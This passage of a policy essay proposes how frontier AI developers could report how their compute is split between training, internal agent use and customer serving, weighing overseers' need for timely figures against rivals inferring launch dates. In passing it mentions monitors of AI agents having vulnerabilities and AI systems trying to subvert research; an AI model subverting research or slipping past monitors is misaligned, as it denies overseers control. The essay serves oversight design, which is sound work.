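| All training | 30% | 30% | 33% | 35% |
| Experiments and evaluation | 28% | 30% | 22% | 20% |
| Internal inference | 12% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| External serving | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

The overtaking is still visible, but the increase looks larger than it was because the year-one ratio is now 0.33 instead of 0.40. Under the guidance, any percentages and rates should come from the rounded figures. If the developer also published the exact ratio of 0.40, a rival could use it to narrow down the figures that the rounding was supposed to protect.

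A regulator could decide how much uncertainty is enough by borrowing a standard from business surveys. British statisticians aim to stop one company from working out another's figure to within a set margin, typically 5–25% of the true value. If accounts put serving at 20% of compute and the developer reports only that its ratio of internal inference to serving is between 1 and 2, internal inference could be anywhere from 20% to 40% of compute. The true figure is 25%, so the range extends 20% below it and 60% above it, which would satisfy a 20% margin but not a 25% one.

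The margin is a judgement, and official practice has no scientifically correct number for it. Ritchie (2022) describes a team at the UK's Office for National Statistics that required at least ten contributors behind each published result. Its work suggested that opportunities for differencing fell quickly once the minimum rose above five or six, so ten seemed very safe. Ten later became the most popular threshold for research outputs worldwide, but Ritchie says there is still no statistical case for it. A regulator would do better to test its bands on real compute splits and public accounts than to copy a width from another field.

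The most important remedy is to check every new disclosure against everything already public. The Government Analysis Function recommends using the same categories in every table and comparing new releases with the standard published ones. For a compute split, the public material would include accounts, capacity figures, documentation published under the EU's code, and credible outside estimates. Someone should try to reconstruct the withheld figures from these sources before the developer publishes anything.

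This takes expert time, and it can't catch everything. British officials don't have to check consistency with every one-off table they have released if the work would be unreasonable. An AI regulator also wouldn't control the figures that developers and journalists publish. A new prospectus could expose a ratio that had been safe for years, and the regulator couldn't then take it back. Bands should therefore be wide enough to remain safe after some future disclosures, particularly if the developer is about to sell shares to the public.

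The Government Analysis Function points out that there is little reason to collect information if the protected version is of little use to anyone. But too little protection may also damage the data. sdcTools warns that a company worried about exposure may refuse to answer a survey, or give inaccurate information if the survey is compulsory. A developer with the same worry could relabel its compute, so publishing a less detailed split may encourage it to record its compute more honestly.

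### Matching the format to the purpose

The table compares the main formats. The last column assumes that an auditor checks some of the underlying jobs but can't check them all.

| Format | Question answered | What a rival can infer | Ease of relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven uses | Has internal inference overtaken serving, and which uses gave up compute? | The bet on post-training, and possibly the timing of a launch | Easy between similar uses, such as mid-training and post-training |
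| Research against serving | How much compute serves customers? | Little beyond what detailed accounts show | Fairly hard, with only one boundary to move |
| Four groups | Has internal inference overtaken serving, and what broadly changed? | Reliance on agents and some timing; the bet if outsiders can estimate pre-training | Moderate, because moved compute must appear in another group |
| Exact ratio | Has internal inference overtaken serving, and by how much? | Reliance on agents; their share of compute if accounts reveal serving | Easy, because compute can move to a use that isn't reported |
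| Ratio in bands | Has internal inference overtaken serving? | Reliance on agents, within a range | Easy near the edge of a band |
| Growth index for one activity | Has the activity grown since the base year? | Its growth rate; its size if one year's figure leaks | Easy if the developer can change the definition |
| Threshold notice | Has internal inference crossed the line? | That the line was crossed, and roughly when | Easy near the line |

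The ratio in bands is the best choice for public reporting on automation because it answers the main question and withstands some differencing. An overseer that has to explain why the ratio changed needs the four groups, or three groups plus a separate training line where a promise requires one.

A growth index suits a promise to slow down, as long as it measures growth from the date of the promise and the developer can't change the definition afterwards. A threshold notice suits a rule that triggers an audit, because the regulator only needs to know when to look more closely. The split between research and serving is useful mainly to investors. The seven-way split is too revealing for routine publication, but an auditor needs it to confirm that the coarser figures are correct.

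None of these formats shows how much compute goes to safety. Safety work is spread across training, experiments, evaluation and internal inference, so a developer would have to report it as a separate share of research compute. The regulator would then also have to check what outsiders could infer by combining that share with the other published figures, because Anthropic's two safety percentages were enough for outsiders to work out an upper limit on the compute used by its research agents.

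## Choosing the delay, the frequency and the recipients

A developer can choose its categories well and still give away the date of its next launch by reporting too often or too soon. Here are two figures for an invented developer over six months:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, as a share of all compute | 20% | 20% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 20% |
| Internal inference ÷ external serving | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

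A rival wants the first row, because it shows a large training run that lasted from around the start of March to around the end of May. An overseer wants the second, because the ratio passes 1 in May, when the developer's own agents begin using more compute than its customers do.

If the developer's total compute and its external serving stay level, longer reporting periods give these averages:

| Period | Training | Ratio |
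|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 28% | 0.53 |
| Second quarter | 37% | 1.10 |
| Half-year | 33% | 0.82 |

A rival can tell from the quarterly figures that training rose, but not whether the developer trained one large model for three months or slowly expanded its training. The half-year average hides the training run completely, but it also puts the ratio below 1, even though agents began using more compute than customers in May.

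Quarterly averages obscure the timing of the run only because it crossed from one quarter into the next. If it had started in April, the averages for the two quarters would be 20% and 45%, and a rival could date the run almost as accurately as from monthly figures. Quarterly reports therefore also need a delay.

A short pause is harder to see than a long run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Suppose that this work normally took 10% of OpenAI's compute and that the chips stood idle during the pause. The reported share would then be:

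| Reporting period | Share with the pause |
|---|---|
| One month | 5.5% |
| Two months, with a week of the pause in each | 7.7% in each month |
| One quarter | 8.5% |
| Half a year | 9.2% |
| One year | 9.6% |

A monthly report would show the pause clearly if it fell within one month, but a quarterly report would show a drop of 1.5 points, which could easily be ordinary variation.

When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, though, its chips probably didn't stand idle. Other models took up most of the freed capacity, so by OpenAI's percentages the chips allocated to reinforcement learning as a whole fell by only about 2%. Even a weekly report would not have revealed the restriction if it gave only one figure for all training. To confirm that a developer has paused work on a particular model, someone has to look at the jobs running on that model.

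### Two clocks

How long a figure stays useful to a rival depends mostly on how far away the launch is. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, report that Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If the invented developer also waits six weeks after training ends, it launches its model in mid-July. The March figure is the first to show the run, and its value to a rival depends on when it appears:

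| Delay after the end of the month | March figure appears | Warning before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| One month | End of April | About two and a half months |
| Three months | End of June | About two weeks |
| Six months | End of September | None |

In this case, a delay of three and a half months would be just enough. A longer run or longer testing would require a longer delay. Maheshwari and colleagues also describe internal use as lasting weeks or months. A regulator would have to set a very long delay for it to always be long enough.

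The delay doesn't have to last years, because leads in AI are short, as the quick imitations of o1 and AlphaFold 2 suggest. Once a model is on sale, rivals can learn more from studying it than from knowing what share of the developer's compute went into training it.

Overseers need the figures sooner. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents grew at least twelvefold between the start of April and mid-August 2026. With a six-month delay, an overseer would have read the figure for early April in October, after the whole rise had taken place. Even with a three-month delay, the overseer would have been reading July's figure in October, and most of the rise came after July's figure.

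METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), which advised the US government on its AI policy, argued more generally that policymakers will miss rapid changes in research automation unless someone measures them frequently. An overseer therefore needs the figures within weeks, while a rival should wait at least until the launch, which may mean a delay of several months, so a good schedule has to give different readers the figures at different times.

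### Ways to delay a figure

Publishing after the launch best matches the rival's timeline, because the delay lengthens automatically when training or testing takes longer. Charnock and colleagues suggest something similar for information about how an internal model is related to the developer's public ones, which is also sensitive. Auditors and regulators would learn it first, and the public after a short delay.

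If publication is tied to a model's launch, the developer can delay it by launching later. The developer may also never release a model that it uses heavily for its own research, and overseers have most reason to ask about such models. Charnock and colleagues raise a related objection to reporting internal use in system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. Research work that isn't tied to a particular release could go unreported. The rule therefore needs a final date, such as twelve months after training, by which the developer must publish even if it hasn't launched the model.

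A fixed delay is easier to enforce, since anyone can check a date. But it will be too short for some models and too long for others.

Rolling averages seem to allow frequent reports without exposing any single month. In the example, the three-month averages for training are 28% in March, 37% in April, 45% in May and 37% in June. Each new average adds one month and drops another, so a rival can work backwards:

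new month − dropped month = 3 × (new average − old average)

The three-month average rises by 8.3 points from March to April, so April's share must be 25 points higher than January's. (The rounded figures give a close estimate of 27 points.) A rival who knows that training normally takes about 20% can recover the whole series. The developer can prevent this by publishing the average only once every three months, but then it is an ordinary quarterly average.

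Developers could also give notice as soon as a figure crosses a threshold. US-listed companies must already report a material cyberattack within four days and describe once a year how they manage the risk of attacks. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same combination for AI incidents. METR suggested in 2025 that developers notify the government when a training run exceeds a set level of compute or capability.

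Notices give the fastest warning, so who receives them matters a great deal. If the invented developer had to announce publicly that training had passed 40% of its compute, rivals would learn about the run in March, sooner than from a monthly report. Rivals would learn nothing from the notice if it went only to a regulator.

One busy week also shouldn't trigger a notice. One solution is to use a four-week average. Suppose the ratio of internal inference to external serving is normally 0.8 and jumps to 1.3 for a week. The average rises only to about 0.93, so no notice goes out. If the ratio stays at 1.3, the average passes 1 in the second week and a notice goes out.

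The last option is to send confidential reports promptly and publish a summary later. This table compares it with the others, assuming that readers undo the rolling averages wherever they can:

| Scheme | Overseer learns that agents overtook customers | Rival learns of the March training run |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at launch | Mid-July | Mid-July |
| Publish everything six months late | End of November | End of September |
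| Publish rolling averages a month late | End of June | End of April |
| Publish threshold notices at once | May | March |
| Report confidentially after one month and publish after six | End of June | End of September |

The last scheme is the only one in which the overseer finds out before the launch and the rival finds out after it. Adding a confidential threshold notice would improve it further, because the overseer would find out in May. The drawback is that the public has to rely for several months on an official who may miss the significance of a figure or prefer not to act on it.

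### Who should receive the figures

The main reason to publish is that outside experts can catch mistakes a small office would miss, but rivals can also read whatever is published. Charnock and colleagues would let developers decide, for now, which facts to publish and which to give only to regulators. This arrangement is weak for compute splits because companies tend to volunteer the figures that make them look good.

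Chan and colleagues advise governments to build systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. The metrics they consider most promising for this include compute distribution, the capital share, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research.

Industry totals protect individual developers fairly well, but they hide the change that would worry an overseer most, which is one company racing ahead with automation. Suppose five developers use 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 units of compute for internal inference, for a total of 100. If the smallest triples its use to 24, the total rises to 116. A reader who sees only the total can't tell this from a year in which all five grew by 16%.

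Totals can also leak information when there are so few developers. The largest one can subtract its own 40 units from the total and learn that the other four use 60 between them. It is still useful to publish an industry total, provided that the regulator holds each developer's figures separately.

Regulators can compare developers and have the power to act on what they find. But a government database of several developers' splits would be a new and obvious target for hackers, which is a good reason to send the regulator a few monthly figures and leave the job logs with the developer.

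An outside auditor can inspect those logs under a confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues recommend either such an agreement or a private report to a regulator for compute figures that a developer can't summarise safely or that might encourage a race. An annual audit is a good way to find relabelled compute, but it is too infrequent to catch sudden changes quickly. If agents began using more compute than customers in May, an auditor who came the following January would find out eight months late.

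Outside evaluators embedded in the company can watch the figures as they change. One METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. If a team relabeled its work, an evaluator with similar access to the job logs could ask why while the people who made the change still remembered the reason.

#### Reports in several tiers

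METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how several levels of access can work together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR published a report on the whole industry. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to block it.

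The companies still had a lot of control. Any of them could have left without the public finding out, as long as it did so before approving the use of its information. They could redact any non-public fact about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admits that, because it depends on good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

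These terms would be too loose for reporting a compute split, because a developer could take part while its figures were reassuring and quietly leave in the quarter when they weren't. METR called the exercise a pilot and said it was not designed to provide robust accountability.

Redaction can also weaken an evaluation by limiting who can discuss the evidence. A METR staff member who worked on the report describes this problem in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance by its connection to risk, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When the redactions were finished and the group could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations that the group had missed.

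Reporting a compute split could avoid some of this because the regulator can settle the list of figures in advance. Nobody would have to justify asking for the ratio each quarter or negotiate over whether to publish it. But a small group can still misread a number. A sudden rise in internal inference could mean that agents have taken over a new kind of research or that a faulty program ran all weekend, and the evaluators may need specialists to tell them which.

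The METR staff member would prefer a much more open arrangement, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes as part of a deal between the United States and China. Everyone could see almost anything that an AI researcher could see. This would make a compute split easy to check, but Planned Obsolescence concedes that it would also wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets.

Filtered transparency is a milder version of the same idea. American and Chinese auditors would work inside the secure sites where developers do their research and see enough to check that both sides were keeping the agreement. Reports could leave a site only after both sides had approved them and agreed on the redactions. For a compute split, the auditors might see every job, while the published report gave only a range for the ratio.

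The arrangement suits two governments that don't trust each other, because neither can publish the other's secrets. But it also gives each of them a veto over bad news. They could get round this by agreeing on a minimum report that neither can redact, such as the band and a statement that the auditors had full access. The agreement would also need to limit where auditors could work afterwards, because they could easily remember that a developer moved half its pre-training compute to post-training, even though they couldn't memorise a model's weights.

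### What current rules reach

No rule covered here requires a developer to report its full compute split. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the duties common under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act. They include transparency reports, model cards, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports, but not compute splits.

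The European rules come closest on training. Developers can use the EU's documentation form to report a model's training compute to the AI Office, but the figure is a total for one model. Under the EU's code of practice, developers are also asked to describe how a model has been used, including in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal use a developer should give.

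California's law provides a more useful channel. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. According to Mayer Brown (2025), it must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the office to create a confidential way to submit these summaries and to take all necessary precautions. A developer could include its compute split, but it could also comply without mentioning compute, because the duty is to summarise a risk assessment.

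The freedom to set a different schedule affects how soon the overseer learns of changes. A developer that chose to report every six months would have to defend that interval as reasonable, but OpenAI's agent use multiplied in less time than that. New York's RAISE Act is stricter about timing and requires confidential summaries every quarter, as Charnock and colleagues note.

Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds a check on what developers report, through annual independent audits starting from 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers will also send regular summaries of internal-use risk to the state's emergency management agency (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.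 Crossing a compute threshold would not normally count as an incident, but the deadlines show that a state can run a reporting channel fast enough for threshold notices.

The Illinois audits could indirectly cover a developer's compute split. Skadden describes them as audits of compliance, and according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a developer's published safety framework must cover the risks of internal use. If a developer promised in its framework to reassess those risks whenever its research agents' compute doubled, an auditor would need compute records to check that it had done so. If the framework didn't mention compute, the auditor might have no reason to look at those records. A state that wants the split could get it by requiring such a promise in every framework.

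The law protects secrets by requiring two versions of the audit report. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) explains that a developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, publish a redacted version, and send copies to two state bodies. An investigator could therefore find out years later whether a developer had misreported its compute. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the law protects employees who raise safety concerns. This could matter here because the employees told to relabel compute are the most likely to notice that it has been relabelled.

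Developers accept some version of this approach. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposes that developers publish their safety frameworks, with reasonable protection for sensitive information. But what counts as reasonable is open to dispute, and a compute split is the sort of information a developer would want to redact.

The newest promises are to accept embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei made one for Anthropic in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had made one for OpenAI. Whether the evaluators will see compute splits depends on the access each company gives them. An evaluator who can question staff and test models, but can't open the job logs, would have to take the company's figures on trust. The pledges are also voluntary, so a company could end the arrangement if it became inconvenient.

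### A reporting schedule

The schedule below gives each reader the least detailed figure that answers its question, at a time that suits its own timetable. The four groups and the ratio are the same as in the previous section.

| Figure | Who sees it | When | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs and the full seven-way split | Embedded evaluator, on the developer's premises | At any time | Outside auditor, who samples jobs once a year |
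| Monthly four-group split, exact ratio and safety share | Regulator | Within 30 days of the end of the month | Embedded evaluator |
| Notice that the four-week ratio has entered a new band | Regulator | Within four days | Embedded evaluator |
| Quarterly ratio, in bands | The public | 90 days after the end of the quarter | Regulator, against the monthly figures |
| Yearly split in three groups, rounded to five points | The public | Six months after the end of the year | Outside auditor |

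The regulator's monthly reports are more frequent than the 90-day reports that Charnock and colleagues propose. Suppose something changes on the first day of a reporting period and the report arrives 30 days after the period ends. A monthly report reveals the change after about 60 days, and a 90-day report after about 120. OpenAI's median agent use was doubling every 43 days in the autumn of 2026. At that rate, use would grow about 2.6 times in 60 days and almost seven times in 120.

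Monthly reports needn't be long. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal that the depth of a report should depend on how much has changed since the last one, and they expect most of the cost to come from setting up the system. In a month when little has changed, the developer could send the figures with a sentence confirming that its counting rules are the same.

The 90-day delay for the public ratio allows for the gap between a model's first internal use and its launch. Staff may use agents more heavily when they get a better model, so a sudden rise in the ratio could reveal that a launch is near. The delay should comfortably cover a six-week gap and will usually cover a three-month one. If the gap is longer, the published ratio would still reveal only a move between bands.

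The yearly split combines training with experiments and evaluation, so readers can't use it to date a training run. Rounding makes it harder to recover the exact ratio by combining the yearly split with the quarterly bands. Company accounts can appear much sooner than either public figure. Anthropic, for example, published its third-quarter accounts about five weeks after the quarter ended. Just before each release, the regulator should therefore check again whether readers could work out withheld figures by subtracting one published figure from another.

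For the invented developer, the schedule would work like this:

- **End of April.** The regulator sees that training rose to 45% of compute in March. Rivals see nothing.
- **Around 20 May.** The four-week ratio has passed 1, and the developer notifies the regulator. The regulator asks the embedded evaluator which jobs caused the rise.
- **End of June.** The public learns that the ratio was between 0.5 and 1 in the first quarter.
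- **Mid-July.** The developer launches its model.
- **End of September.** The public learns that the ratio was between 1 and 2 in the second quarter.
- **End of June the following year.** The public gets the yearly split.

Rivals never learn the date of the training run from these reports. The regulator learns that agents have overtaken customers about two months before the launch. The public waits a further four months, which is a long time if the regulator does nothing, so the regulator should be able to publish a band early when it finds a serious risk, after giving the developer a short period to object.

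The schedule also needs protection against the weaknesses of voluntary evaluation. The regulator should apply the same redactions every quarter. If a developer stops reporting or ends its evaluator's access, the regulator should announce it within days. The evaluator should have a fixed term and pay that doesn't depend on the developer's approval, since METR's experience suggests that even a careful evaluator will soften its report to keep a good relationship with the developer.

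Several states could receive the same reports. Maheshwari and colleagues have written a standard for internal-use risk reports that is meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU. Those reports could include a page of compute figures, with one set of definitions and one publication date so that nobody can work out withheld figures by comparing regulators' versions.

A weaker version could begin without any new law. A developer could add the four groups and the ratio to the confidential summary it already sends to California each quarter, and give an outside auditor access to the job logs. The regulator would notice changes up to two months later than under the monthly schedule, and the developer could stop reporting at any time. But the first few reports would show whether the definitions work and how much the ratio varies in an ordinary month, which a regulator needs to know before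 setting sensible bands and thresholds.
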